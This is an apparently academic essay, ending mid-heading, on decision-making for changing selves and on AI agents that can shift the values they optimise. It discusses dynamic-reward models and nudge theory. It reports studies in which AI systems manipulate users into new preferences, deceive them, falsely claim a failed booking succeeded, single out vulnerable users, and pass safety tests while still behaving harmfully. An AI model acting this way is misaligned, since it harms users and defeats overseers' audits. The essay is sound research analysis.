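The value of an option is the average of U over its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the person now thinks each outcome is if she takes that option. She should choose the option with the highest value. Pettigrew uses only her present beliefs because all her selves want their beliefs to be true. None can complain if she relies on her best current evidence. Her other selves could complain if she considered only her present values.

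Suppose a woman is deciding whether to have a child. She now gives childlessness a utility of 8 and parenthood 3. If she becomes a parent, her later self will give parenthood 9. If she doesn't, her later self will give childlessness 7. Let α be the weight of her present self and 1 − α the weight of whichever later self comes to exist, and ignore her past selves. Then

parenthood = 3α + 9(1 − α) = 9 − 6α

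childlessness = 8α + 7(1 − α) = 7 + α

Parenthood wins if 9 − 6α is greater than 7 + α, which means that α must be below 2/7, or about 0.29.

| Weight of present self | Parenthood | Childlessness | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 7.0 | parenthood |
| 0.2 | 7.8 | 7.2 | parenthood |
| 2/7 | 7.3 | 7.3 | tie |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 7.5 | childlessness |
| 1 | 3.0 | 8.0 | childlessness |

The threshold depends on two margins. Her present self prefers childlessness by 5, and the later parent is better satisfied than the later childless self by 2, so the threshold is 2/(5 + 2). Pettigrew's own example reverses these margins. Aneri is choosing between becoming a conservation officer and joining the police, which would make her value conformity more. Her present self prefers conservation by 2, but the later police officer would be better satisfied by 5. She should therefore join the police unless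 her present self has a weight above 5/7.

Small doubts about the future can matter a lot. If the woman thinks there is a 30% chance that she will still assign parenthood a utility of only 3 after the child arrives, the expected utility for her later self falls from 9 to 7.2. Parenthood then scores higher only if α is below 1/26. She has to base that 30% largely on other people's experience, so Paul's worry returns as a practical problem. The method can handle uncertainty, but its result may depend on an estimate that she can't make with much confidence.

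### Who sets the weights?

Pettigrew's later piece for Open for Debate, *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), describes a person as a collective whose current member makes the decisions until the next one takes over. The current self may give her own values some extra weight. But she must also give some weight to the values of later selves, because her choices affect them, and perhaps to those of past selves who made sacrifices for her. Pettigrew admits that these duties allow a wide range of choices, and he thinks it can be rational for the woman either to have a child or not to.

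That is tolerable when she sets the weights herself, because people are generally free to decide how much to sacrifice for their own futures. An outside agent has no such freedom with someone else's life. If it set the weights, it could justify either result in the table by choosing a number above or below 2/7.

Even equal weights wouldn't determine the choice, because someone has to decide how many selves to count. If the woman has one present self and one later self, each gets half the weight and she stays childless. If each of her next forty years counts as a separate self, her present self gets 1/41 of the weight and she becomes a parent.

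### Putting different selves on one scale

The calculation also assumes that the later parent's 9 means the same as the present self's 9. On a utility scale, as on a temperature scale, the zero and the size of the unit are conventions. To measure one self's utilities, we can call her worst outcome 0 and her best outcome 10. If she is indifferent between becoming a parent for certain and a gamble with a 30% chance of the best outcome and a 70% chance of the worst, parenthood gets 3. This method scales each self's utilities separately, so we can't use it to compare one self's numbers with another's.

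If we set every self's worst outcome at 0 and her best at 10, inventing a worse form of torture would raise the utility of ordinary things like lemon ice cream. The economist John Harsanyi proposed asking people to imagine themselves in each position and say which they would prefer. For a choice like parenthood, this requires the kind of imagination that Paul thinks we lack.

Looking for something whose value hasn't changed doesn't quite work either, because it can give a person's old and new values a common unit but not a common zero. Aneri may say that she likes chocolate ice cream as much as she did before she joined the police. But a complete outcome includes her career as well as her dessert, and she now values every such outcome differently. At most, having chocolate instead of vanilla still adds as much to her life as it used to.

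Pettigrew's solution is to compare differences. Before having a child, the woman valued parenthood at 3, childlessness at 8 and some bad outcome at 2. Once she is a parent, she might judge that parenthood has risen in value for her by as much as the old gap between childlessness and the bad outcome. That gap is 6, so parenthood has risen to 9. Two judgements of this kind are enough to fix both the unit and the zero. They require her to remember accurately how much she used to value things, and people may exaggerate how different they used to be. She also has to estimate these judgements before she becomes a parent and can make them.

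### When the choice decides which selves exist

The zero matters because the later parent exists only if the woman has a child, so changing the parent's zero affects only one side of the comparison. If the same selves existed whatever she chose, adding 2 to all of one self's utilities would raise both options by the same amount and leave the comparison unchanged. If we lower all the parent's utilities by 2, parenthood falls from 9 to 7, and childlessness wins if the present self has any weight at all. If we raise them by 1, the weight the present self must exceed for childlessness to win rises from 2/7 to 3/8. Neither change would alter any choice the parent makes, so an outside agent couldn't find the right zero by watching her.

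It is also unclear whether the later parent should have a say. If the woman stays childless, there will never be a parent to complain that she was ignored. But if only the selves who will exist whatever she chooses count, then neither later self counts, and the present self decides alone. She would then never have reason to choose a life she doesn't already prefer, even if she would come to value it far more than the one she has.

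Giving possible selves a vote has the opposite danger, because it rewards creating selves who are easy to satisfy. A person has limited ability to choose her future values, but an outside agent with enough influence might be able to choose among many possible later selves. AI researchers run into this problem when they write an agent's objective as a reward function.

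## What happens when an agent optimises values that it can also change?

Developers often train an AI system by letting it search for behaviour that earns a high total score from a reward function. When the scores represent a person's preferences, developers usually treat those preferences as fixed. Carroll and colleagues drop this assumption in their *dynamic reward Markov decision process* (DR-MDP), a model in which the person's reward function can change, including through the agent's own actions.

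### A reward function for each state of mind

At each step, the model includes the state of the outside world, *s*, and the person's cognitive state, θ (theta). For Alice, *s* might be the contents of her fridge, and θ everything that affects how she evaluates her dinner. The agent then takes an action, *a*. A transition rule, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), gives the probability that the world will move to s′ and Alice to θ′, so a single action can change both what is in her fridge and how she evaluates her dinner.

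Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ, which scores every action in every situation, including actions the agent takes while the person is in another cognitive state. Alice in the morning can therefore have a view about what the assistant should do for Alice in the evening, and vice versa.

A policy is best according to a given θ if it earns the highest expected total when R_θ scores every step. A θ is reachable if it could arise under some policy. Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best according to every reachable θ. In an unambiguous situation, the agent can do what is best according to all of a person's possible selves, but in an ambiguous one somebody has to decide which selves' scores count.

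The model also assumes that the agent knows all the reward functions and how its actions affect them. No real agent knows this much, but the assumption is useful because any remaining difficulty can't come from ignorance of what the person wants.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy content. If it does, Bob becomes (or stays) a conspiracy theorist. If it does nothing, he goes back to his natural state. The two Bobs score the system's actions like this:

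| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | +100 |

Natural Bob wants the system never to show him this content, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while Influenced Bob wants it always to show him the content, even if he recovers. No policy is best for both, so the situation is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose the system maximises *real-time reward*, where Bob scores each step by the values he holds during it. If the system leaves him alone for *n* steps, it earns 10*n*. If it pushes conspiracy content at every step, the first push earns −100, because natural Bob scores it, and each later push earns 100. The total is −100 + 100(*n* − 1), or 100*n* − 200.

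| Steps (*n*) | Leave Bob alone | Push every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Once the system plans more than two steps ahead, it does best by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. This requires no intention to manipulate him, because the system maximises a total that depends partly on his state of mind. A recommender system that learns to maximise clicks over a long period has much the same objective, since each click depends on the viewer's preferences at the time. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, a viewer's ratings could rise just because the system kept showing her things she slightly liked. Bob's system goes further and accepts a loss now to make Bob easier to please later.

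An agent can also change someone's tastes without showing or telling them anything. Carroll and colleagues imagine a version of the cooking game *Overcooked* in which a person and a robot make soup together. Each dish needs three onions but only one plate, and the person comes to enjoy whichever item she delivers. If she at first enjoys only plates, a robot that maximises her real-time reward has an incentive to block her way to the plates until she gives up and carries onions. Once she likes onions, each dish gives her three chances to do something she enjoys instead of one.

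### Serving the values a person starts with

An obvious remedy is to score every step with the reward function the person had at the start. The system would then gain nothing by making Bob easier to please, because changes to his reward function wouldn't affect the score.

This protects Bob if he is in his natural state when the system learns his values. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist, the system will show him conspiracy content at every step. If he recovers, it will push him back and ignore his objections, because it still uses the old scores. This is lock-in for a single person. Learning his values again every few months might not help, since a Bob kept in that state would ask for more of the same. The kitchen robot would have a similar incentive. If a player began by caring only about plates, the robot might stop her from ever picking up an onion, in case she found she liked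 it.

Serving someone's initial values can also change those values. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to, and once he lives as a poet, he'll hate it. An assistant that uses his initial scores will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he then scores that life at −10 a step. It would do the same if he scored it at −1,000, because its calculation leaves out his later scores.

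Derek put his ambition ahead of his happiness, and that seems a fair reason for the assistant to help him start. It is a much weaker reason to keep pushing him for years after he has tried the life and wants to leave, as the objective requires the assistant to do.

### Longer and shorter horizons

Whether an agent influenced someone depends on what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues compare how the person's cognitive states change over time with how they would have changed if the agent had always done nothing. A policy influences the person if it makes any sequence of these states more or less likely than it would have been had the agent done nothing. An objective creates an *incentive to influence* if every optimal policy for that objective influences the person.

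This definition includes side effects. If acting at random tended to change people, an agent rewarded only for being unpredictable would have an incentive to influence them, even though it gained nothing from the change itself. Similarly, Derek's assistant is aiming for the poetry, and his change of heart is a side effect.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general result about real-time reward. It covers simple cases with a finite number of world states, no chance events, and two cognitive states, where the agent can move the person from the first to the second but not back. Let r̄(changed) be the average reward per step that some policy can sustain in the long run after the change, and r̄(unchanged) the best long-run average without it. If

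r̄(changed) − r̄(unchanged) > ε

for some positive ε, then beyond a certain horizon every optimal policy changes the person. The reason is that the agent pays the cost of the change once but collects the benefit at every later step. If the cost is *C* and the benefit is *g* per step, the change pays for itself after about C/g steps, however large *C* is.

Bob doesn't strictly fit the theorem, because he recovers when the system stops, but the arithmetic is the same. The first push loses 110 points compared with leaving him alone, and each later push gains 90, so the system comes out ahead on the third step. A much smaller gain can be enough if the system plans far enough ahead. Suppose calming Alice's worries about her health would first cause her 300 points of distress, then raise her satisfaction by one point a day. An assistant that plans a month ahead would leave her worries alone, while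 one that plans a year ahead would get rid of them, whether or not they were justified.

This seems to favour agents that plan only a short way ahead. A short horizon does rule out some influence, because the agent has no time to carry it out or to benefit from it. But it also makes the agent ignore later harms. Clickbait earns more from a viewer today than ordinary news does, but leaves her disillusioned with the service afterwards. A system that looks only one step ahead will choose the clickbait. With a longer horizon, it can account for the disillusionment, which was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. But it might also discover that it can make viewers addicted.

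Sometimes an agent does better by influencing a person only if its planning horizon is neither too short nor too long. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, an agent that influences the person loses 10 points on each of the first two steps, then gains 9, 8, 7 and so on as the effect wears off, while an agent that does nothing earns 1 point per step. Influencing the person earns more in total for horizons from 6 to 15 steps, and less for any shorter or longer horizon.

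It can even be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimises. A recommender might choose one video at a time, based on how long it predicts each would keep the viewer on the site. If the company keeps retraining the prediction model on the results, the system will tend towards the policy that maximises viewing over the whole session, at least if the predictions are accurate and the viewers' circumstances don't change much.

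### Eight possible objectives

Since no horizon removes the problem, Carroll and colleagues look at what the agent should maximise. In the table below, R(t, θ) is the reward for what happens at step *t*, as the person would evaluate it in cognitive state θ, and each sum runs over all *n* steps. The person starts in θ₀, is in θₜ at step *t* and ends in θₙ. For natural shifts, p(t, θ) is the probability that she would be in θ at step *t* if the agent did nothing.

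| Objective | What the agent maximises | Motive | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ R(t, θₜ) | the self living through a moment should judge it | changes Bob if *n* is above 2 |
| Final reward | Σ R(t, θₙ) | people judge best in hindsight | changes Bob even if *n* is 1 |
| Initial reward | Σ R(t, θ₀) | the agent gains nothing from pleasing a new self | locks in influenced Bob; makes Derek a poet |
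| Natural shifts reward | Σ Σ p(t, θ) R(t, θ), over steps and states | people should be free to change as they would have anyway | still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ R(t, θₜ), but only with policies that leave the path of θ as it would have been | forbid influence, then please the person | rules out welcome change; may leave only inaction |
| Myopic reward | R(t, θₜ) for the current step | an agent that ignores the future can't plan to change anyone | chooses clickbait; less capable |
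| Privileged reward | Σ R(t, θ*) for one chosen θ* | one set of values is the right one | someone has to choose θ*; can move the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | no single sum; only policies that every θ finds at least as good as inaction | no self should be worse off because the agent exists | often permits only inaction |

Final reward gives the agent the most freedom to manipulate. If the agent influences Bob, the influenced Bob scores the whole episode, including the influence itself, so natural Bob's −100 never counts. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots on people's ratings, can resemble this objective, because people rate a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. If we treat each whole reply as one step, the same training looks more like myopic reward.

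The natural shifts reward is meant to avoid lock-in by letting a person's values develop as they would have without the agent. It fails in Derek's case because, without the agent, he would never have become a poet and would have kept his ambition. The agent therefore scores poetry by the ambitious Derek's values at every step and pushes him into it.

Coherent extrapolated volition is an example of privileged reward in which θ* is the cognitive state of an idealised person. Carroll and colleagues would see nothing wrong with using the right θ* if we knew it, but choosing it is difficult, and nothing else in the model determines the choice.

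### Acting only when every self agrees

The last objective in the table is the most cautious. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total reward of policy π when R_θ scores every step. Carroll and colleagues call a policy *unambiguously desirable* if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ

Their objective, ParetoUD, considers only policies that pass this test. It picks one that no other passing policy could improve on for one self without being worse for another. This can allow an AI system to influence someone. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI system could persuade them to do either. The undecided Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher all agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome, so ParetoUD allows either kind of persuasion but doesn't determine which to choose.

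Such agreement is rare in the other examples. Natural Bob is 110 points worse off for each step on which the system shows him conspiracy content, so every policy except inaction fails the test. ParetoUD also allows Derek's assistant only inaction.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that the rule would often recommend doing nothing in practice, and that robustness alone makes alignment trivial. Their claim that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD is too strong. Inaction always passes the first test, since it is compared with itself, but it fails the second when every self would prefer something else, as in Taylor's case. Their practical worry still seems right. Every reachable self can veto a policy, so adding another can only reduce the number of policies that pass. An agent with more power over people can bring about more selves, including strange ones that object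 to ordinary help. So the more an agent could change Alice, the less it might be allowed to do for her, even if it never intended to change her.

### Inaction, comparable scores and equal standing

Three of the eight objectives and the definition of influence refer to what would happen if the agent did nothing. For a news feed, it isn't clear what doing nothing means, because the stories have to appear in some order. Researchers who study how social media platforms amplify content have compared them with newest-first feeds, random recommendations, other recommender systems and no platform at all. A feed might count as influencing its readers under one comparison but not another. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as inaction and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. They argue that designers should be especially careful about influence where inaction is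 hard to define. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't give designers a baseline to use in the formula.

Real-time reward also needs the scores of different selves to be on the same scale. Suppose we divide influenced Bob's scores by ten, so that they become −10 and +10. He would make the same choices, but the system would earn 10n − 110 by pushing conspiracy content at every step. That is less than the 10n it would earn by not pushing, whatever the horizon, so it would never push. If his score for the content were +20, pushing would earn more than not pushing only over horizons longer than 12 steps. Asking each Bob for his scores may not solve this, because natural Bob could exaggerate his objection to protect himself, influenced Bob could exaggerate in reply, and neither would have a reason to stop.

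The choice of zero for each self, which caused trouble in the decision about having a child, can have an even odder effect here:

| | Do nothing | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Original self | 5 | 0 |
| Changed self | 25 | 20 |

Both selves would rather the agent always did nothing. Yet over three steps, an agent that maximises real-time reward will influence the person twice and then stop, because this yields 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, while doing nothing throughout would total only 15. The agent overrides a unanimous preference because the changed self gives everything higher scores. If those scores meant that the changed self was much happier, one could argue that the agent had helped the person. Carroll and colleagues think it should respect the preference the two selves share, since each self could already have taken the extra happiness into account.

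ParetoUD doesn't need a common scale, because it never compares one self's scores with another's. It gives all reachable selves equal standing. In Bob's case that may seem too generous to the conspiracy theorist, but the model contains no information about which self deserves less. Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch when an AI trainer can nudge her to work out. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once energised she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Her case has exactly the same numbers and transitions as Bob's. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone, but no formula that uses only the information in the model can produce both recommendations.

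The two cases presumably differ in how the change happens and what it does to the person. The reward functions score what the agent does, and can't directly score a move from one cognitive state to another. Bob might be willing to have his mind changed by a good argument but not by a month of misleading videos. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the model so that people can express preferences like this.

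### Training a chatbot on users' approval

All these examples are small and invented. They show that each objective can fail, but not how often training would lead a real system to behave this way. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) looked for such behaviour in a trained model. They further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to be safe, to get a thumbs-up from users simulated by other language models.

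In one setting, users told the chatbot about a harmful urge, such as a temptation to use drugs, and approved of replies that supported it. The chatbot learned to encourage them. In another, the chatbot's ticket-booking tool failed, but users couldn't see the failure. The chatbot learned to claim that it had booked the ticket, or to talk users out of the trip. When users asked political questions, it learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme views. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

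Williams and colleagues then made a few of the users with harmful urges vulnerable, meaning gullible and dependent on the chatbot, while the rest could make their own decisions. Each user's background description hinted at which kind they were. Even when only 2% were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to pick them out and encourage their urges while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. An audit of a hundred random conversations would include about two with vulnerable users.

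The remedies worked only partly. Mixing safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests, which made the problem harder to detect. Using another language model to filter out problematic conversations worked better, though it sometimes led the chatbot to learn subtler manipulation.

In most of these settings, the chatbot got approval by lying to users or agreeing with them, without changing their values. The closest parallel to Bob is a setting in which the chatbot was rewarded by users it had helped to change. These users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and gave the rest of the conversation higher ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues call this setting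 unrealistic, but they expect more powerful training methods to make manipulation more effective. Conversations in all the settings lasted only one or two turns. The experiment is good evidence that training on approval can teach a chatbot to find people's weak points, but it provides little evidence about whether a system would learn to change someone's values over months.

### Proposals from 2026

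Some recent work tries to let an agent follow changing values without freezing or steering them. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, a 2026 survey, describes a proposal by Klassen and colleagues to judge how satisfied each party is over a whole course of events instead of after each output. This helps when someone's requests make sense only as part of a longer plan. But it still leaves a choice among the eight objectives, most of which already add up rewards over a whole course of events.

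*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) studies lock-in by simulating a sudden shift in social norms. It compares an AI system that keeps pulling its user towards old values with one that relaxes its pull while the user adapts. Relaxing the pull frees the user from the old values, and the user does better still if the system also learns faster during the shift. But the system decides when to relax its pull by measuring how far the user has fallen behind the new environment, which assumes that the user ought to catch up. By that measure, someone who kept her principles while her society turned cruel would also count as behind.

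Kanwal and Tran go further in changing the model itself. They separate a person's beliefs from her preferences, and the agent's actions from the way its designers have it present information. They also divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and abstract values. The agent still tries to improve the person's well-being, but only with policies that satisfy certain constraints. One is *inner coherence*, which limits how much the layers of her preferences conflict over time:

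Σ γᵗ D(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε

Here *D* measures the conflict at step *t* (with *s* now including the person's beliefs), γ can give less weight to distant conflicts, and ε is the maximum conflict allowed. Kanwal and Tran want the agent to help people make everyday choices that match their deeper commitments. But the formula measures only conflict, so an assistant could satisfy it equally well by persuading Alice to stop caring about her health, which would also end the conflict between her craving and her values.

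Another constraint, *reflective endorsement*, sets a limit on how dissatisfied the person's final self can be with what happened. That would protect Derek, who would hate having become a poet, but not Bob, who is delighted with how he became a conspiracy theorist. Bob's protection would have to come from the limits on manipulation that Kanwal and Tran also want. To write those limits, the designers would need a way to tell manipulation from acceptable influence that doesn't depend on Bob's later approval.

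## Does a person's later approval make a change of values legitimate?

A recommender turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and he is delighted with the result. Few people would conclude from his delight that the recommender did nothing wrong. Yet people often treat later approval as a justification, as when parents make a reluctant child practise the piano and expect thanks in ten years.

Bob's case is fairly easy because the content that changed him was misleading. Suppose instead that a novel contains no false claims or faulty logic, but reliably turns altruistic readers into egoists who are glad they read it. Ruth gives away a fifth of her income and volunteers at a hospice on Saturdays. After reading the novel, she stops doing both, buys a boat, and thinks she used to live for everyone except herself. She may have learnt something important about her life, or the book may have damaged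 her. If an outside agent recommended the novel knowing it would have this effect, was the agent acting on Ruth's behalf?

### Better off, as judged by themselves

A *nudge* is a reminder, warning, default setting or similar device that steers people's choices but leaves all their options open. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein wrote in their 2008 book *Nudge* that nudges should "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". Sunstein explains in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017) that the aim is people's welfare, and that their own judgements are a good but imperfect test of whether a nudge has improved it.

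The test works well when people already want what the nudge helps them get. In one of Sunstein's examples, Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medication but sometimes forgets, so he is glad when his doctor texts him reminders. In another, Ted wishes he had never started smoking, and finally quits because he can't bear the pictures on cigarette packets. Both men would have approved of the nudge beforehand as well as afterwards.

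It is less clear how many people are like Ted. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any self-control issue, and 70% said they did. Sugden (2017), in a reply also called *Better off, as judged by themselves*, objects that the question covered every part of life and any issue, however small. It also began by telling people that many others believe they have such issues, which is itself a nudge. Sugden would rather count the people who use tools to restrain themselves. At one British betting firm with 2.7 million online customers, a "panic button" locked about 3,000 accounts a week, or one in 900.

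A person's later approval is a weak test of a nudge when the nudge produces the approval. In an example from Sunstein, Jonathan liked talking on his phone while driving until vivid warnings put him off, and now he can't imagine why anyone does it. He didn't want to change, but he is glad he did. Mary's employer enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited cover, and she prefers it to the alternatives. If she had started out in an expensive plan with generous cover, she would have preferred that one. Mary thinks she is better off with whichever plan is the default, so the test can't settle which default to set.

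In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) extend this worry to transformative experiences, where they argue that the test has no unique answer because people might be happy with their choice either way. If an intervention changes what a person cares about, it may also cause her approval, so an agent that cites her approval may be using an effect of the intervention to justify it.

Ruth's case shows how little the test then rules out. If the agent gives her the novel, she becomes an egoist and approves. If it keeps the novel from her, she remains an altruist and, if she ever hears about the book, is glad to have been spared. The test permits both, though it would forbid giving her a book that she would hate having read. Sunstein makes the same point about Gretchen, who starts eating salad when her employer puts it at the front of the cafeteria. If she didn't like the salad, the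 nudge would fail the test. But the test is weakest against the most powerful influences, because any influence that changes people thoroughly enough will pass.

When two nudges both pass, Sunstein suggests either investigating people's welfare directly or seeing what informed people select when they have to choose actively. Neither method is neutral in Ruth's case. She may well be happier with the boat, but when she was an altruist she didn't judge her life mainly by how well it went for her, so an agent that compared her welfare before and after would be using something close to the egoist's standard. As for informed choosers, altruists who know what the novel does would mostly refuse to read it, while people who have read it recommend it, and both groups can claim to be informed.

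Sugden also doubts that a person's judgement after a nudge is fixed. He discusses Thomas, another of Sunstein's examples, who agrees to an operation because his doctor emphasised what he would lose without it. Sunstein supposes that Thomas will be content afterwards. But shortly before the operation, Thomas might read a website that emphasises the risks and wish he had refused. If his judgement depends on the context, it can't determine which context he should choose in. Ruth, too, might be glad about the novel when she is out on the water and ashamed of it when the hospice sends her a Christmas card.

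### Giving the earlier self a vote

One remedy is to stop relying on the judgement of any single self. In 2023 Pettigrew proposed replacing Thaler and Sunstein's test with one based on his weighted sum of a person's selves. Roughly, he would judge a nudge by that combined score instead of by the values the person ends up with. Ruth's later approval would still count, but so would her opposition as an altruist before she read the book.

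The result depends on how much each of them counts. Suppose that Ruth now gives her altruistic life a utility of 9 and the egoist's life 3. If she reads the novel, her later self will give the egoist's life 9. If she doesn't, her later self will give the altruistic life only 6, because other people's troubles will have worn her down. If α is again the weight of her present self, then

reading the novel = 3α + 9(1 − α) = 9 − 6α

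not reading it = 9α + 6(1 − α) = 6 + 3α

Recommending the novel passes if α is below 1/3 and fails if it is above.

Pettigrew does have a reason for a higher α. He argues that people should give more weight to selves who resemble their present one, for example in memories and values. Burri's (2022) *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* explains that this extra weight is meant to stop people dropping their values as soon as some other set would be better satisfied. The extra weight would probably protect Ruth.

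Giving more weight to later selves whose values resemble a person's present ones would discourage changes for the better as much as changes for the worse. In Pettigrew's book, Fernando is deciding whether to commit part of his pension to charity, though his later self would rather spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Weighting by similarity favours committing the money. Burri invents Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity later. By the same reasoning, she should commit her money to the portraits. Burri thinks it would be reasonable to give Fernanda's later self extra weight because its values are morally better, and she notes that Pettigrew's theory allows this.

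Suppose a second novel would turn egoists into altruists. If the weights depend only on similarity, an agent should generally keep both novels away from the people they would change. If the weights also depend on moral quality, the agent can recommend the second novel and withhold the first. But it would then be relying on its own opinion about which values are better, and Thaler and Sunstein's test was supposed to make people's own judgements decisive. Relying on its own opinion may be right in extreme cases, but the agent should admit that this is a different justification from the person's approval.

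### The fox and the grapes

Sunstein is uneasy about counting changed preferences as a success. He quotes the end of George Orwell's *1984*, where the hero has come to love Big Brother, and refers readers to the philosopher Jon Elster. Elster's 1983 book *Sour Grapes* takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls this an *adaptive preference*, one that shifts to fit the available options through a process the person doesn't control or notice. He asks why a just society should aim to satisfy people's wants if a lack of options has shaped those wants.

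The economist Amartya Sen applied the point to poverty. People who have been deprived for a long time may learn to want very little and to take pleasure in small mercies. They may sincerely tell an interviewer that they are content, and a government that relied on their answers would conclude that it had little to do. Someone else could also produce this kind of contentment deliberately. Carroll and colleagues' kitchen robot keeps the player from the plates until she enjoys carrying onions, so her wants adjust to what is available, much as the fox's do in the fable.

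But a person can come to prefer what she can have without fooling herself. Elster distinguished adaptation from learning, and thought the difference would show when the missing options became available. Someone who has tried city life and prefers her village will still prefer it when she can afford a flat in the city, but someone who told herself that cities are horrible because she couldn't afford to live in one may change her mind once she can. He also distinguished adaptation from deliberately training oneself to want what is possible. People who do this tend to look for more good in what they have, while the fox in the fable runs down the grapes he can't reach.

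Donald Bruckner went further in 2009 and argued that many adaptive preferences are fully rational. A pianist who injures her hand and comes to love teaching has adapted to her circumstances, and she would gain nothing by longing to perform for the rest of her life. Bruckner separates good adaptations from bad ones by the person's own appraisal of them. Dale Dorsey argued in 2017 that adaptation doesn't make a preference count for less, and that any good reason to discount the preference lies elsewhere.

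Bruckner and Dorsey seem right that an agent can't dismiss a preference just because it fits a person's circumstances. Nearly everyone's preferences do, including those of the rich. But Bruckner's way of sorting preferences still has the original problem, since a person who has accepted deprivation thoroughly enough may also approve of having accepted it.

None of this counts against the novel. Ruth can still give her money away, so she hasn't turned against charity to console herself for losing the option. She would pass Elster's check, because having the chance to give doesn't revive her wish to do it. She also passes Bruckner's if she approves of her egoism when she thinks it over. Elster's check would be more useful if she had lost her job before reading the book. She might then have decided that charity was pointless because she could no longer afford it, and a new salary would help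 show whether that was the reason.

### Values that someone else put there

In his 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*, the philosopher Alfred Mele gives an example against any test based only on a person's present state of mind. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but more easy-going, and values many other things above her work. Their dean wants more publications from Beth, so he has brainwashers secretly remove the values that compete with her work and give her Ann's. Beth is now as devoted to philosophy as Ann is, and when she reflects on her new values, she endorses them wholeheartedly.

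Mele thinks endorsement is not enough, because Beth endorses her values as Ann does but governs her own life less fully. Ann developed her values using her own ability to assess and revise them, whereas the brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to do so. Since the two women's present attitudes match, the difference must lie in how they acquired them.

Harry Frankfurt, whose examples of addicts introduced the idea of endorsement, drew the opposite conclusion about such cases. He held that what matters is how a person's will is organised now, so a manipulator could give her a new character that was truly hers. This position is consistent as an account of whether Beth is responsible for what she does. It would be disastrous as a rule for outside agents, because it would allow them to replace someone's values with whichever ones were easiest to satisfy, provided they did so thoroughly.

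It's hard to say whether the novel bypassed Ruth's judgement. She read it attentively and may have argued with it in the margins. But it has the same effect on nearly every altruist who reads it, which might suggest that their own thinking makes little difference. Convincing nearly everyone can't be the problem by itself, since a good mathematical proof also convinces nearly everyone who follows it. But we can check a proof against a standard that doesn't depend on whether anyone is convinced, and there may be no such standard for whether to live for oneself or for others.

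John Christman suggests asking the person how she came to hold a value. In a 1991 version of his account, a value is her own if she did not resist its development, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to it. Her reflection must also be minimally rational and free from influences that prevent her from examining herself. This test can rule out some values that the person endorses. A man may be proud of his devotion to a political cause until he realises that he took it up to impress a friend, and then find that he can't take it seriously any more.

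Beth might likewise be furious when she learns what the dean did. Or she might thank him, because she now loves philosophy and thinks her old life was a waste. Christman's requirement about reflection is meant to exclude such gratitude, since the brainwashing may have produced it. But like procedural independence, the requirement is hard to apply unless we already know which influences corrupt a person's reflection.

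Ruth knows exactly where her egoism came from and doesn't object to it. If someone had explained on page 10 what was happening to her, she would probably have put the book down, but by page 300 she would have happily read on. Christman's condition therefore gives a clear answer only if we decide at which page to ask her.

### Persuasion that works whatever the message

Another suggestion is that persuasion is suspect if it would have worked whatever its content. Suppose a speaker wins over a crowd with his voice, the lighting and some well-timed pauses, and could have won them over to the opposite view in the same way. His listeners haven't responded to any reason for the view they now hold.

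In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI systems' false claims were about as persuasive as their true ones. The criterion explains why many people would find that disturbing even if they agreed with the conclusions.

However, some of the attachments people value most also fail this criterion. A woman who grew up in Leeds may love Leeds, but if her parents had moved to Lyon when she was a baby, she would probably love Lyon. The same goes for her love of her family. Hardly anyone would call this brainwashing. One could reply that she would not have loved just any place she grew up in. She might have hated a town where people treated her badly, so her affection does depend on what the town is like, even though she could have loved many others. That reply seems fair, but it turns a simple criterion into a question of degree.

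The criterion also misses manipulation that works through content. The novel passes because Ruth would still be at the hospice on Saturdays if the publisher had replaced it with a guide to beekeeping. Yet someone might have written the novel to exploit a weakness that altruists share, such as exhaustion or guilt. It would still pass, because changing the words would remove the effect. An agent that knows a great deal about one person could write such a book just for her.

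### Working towards a value one doesn't yet have

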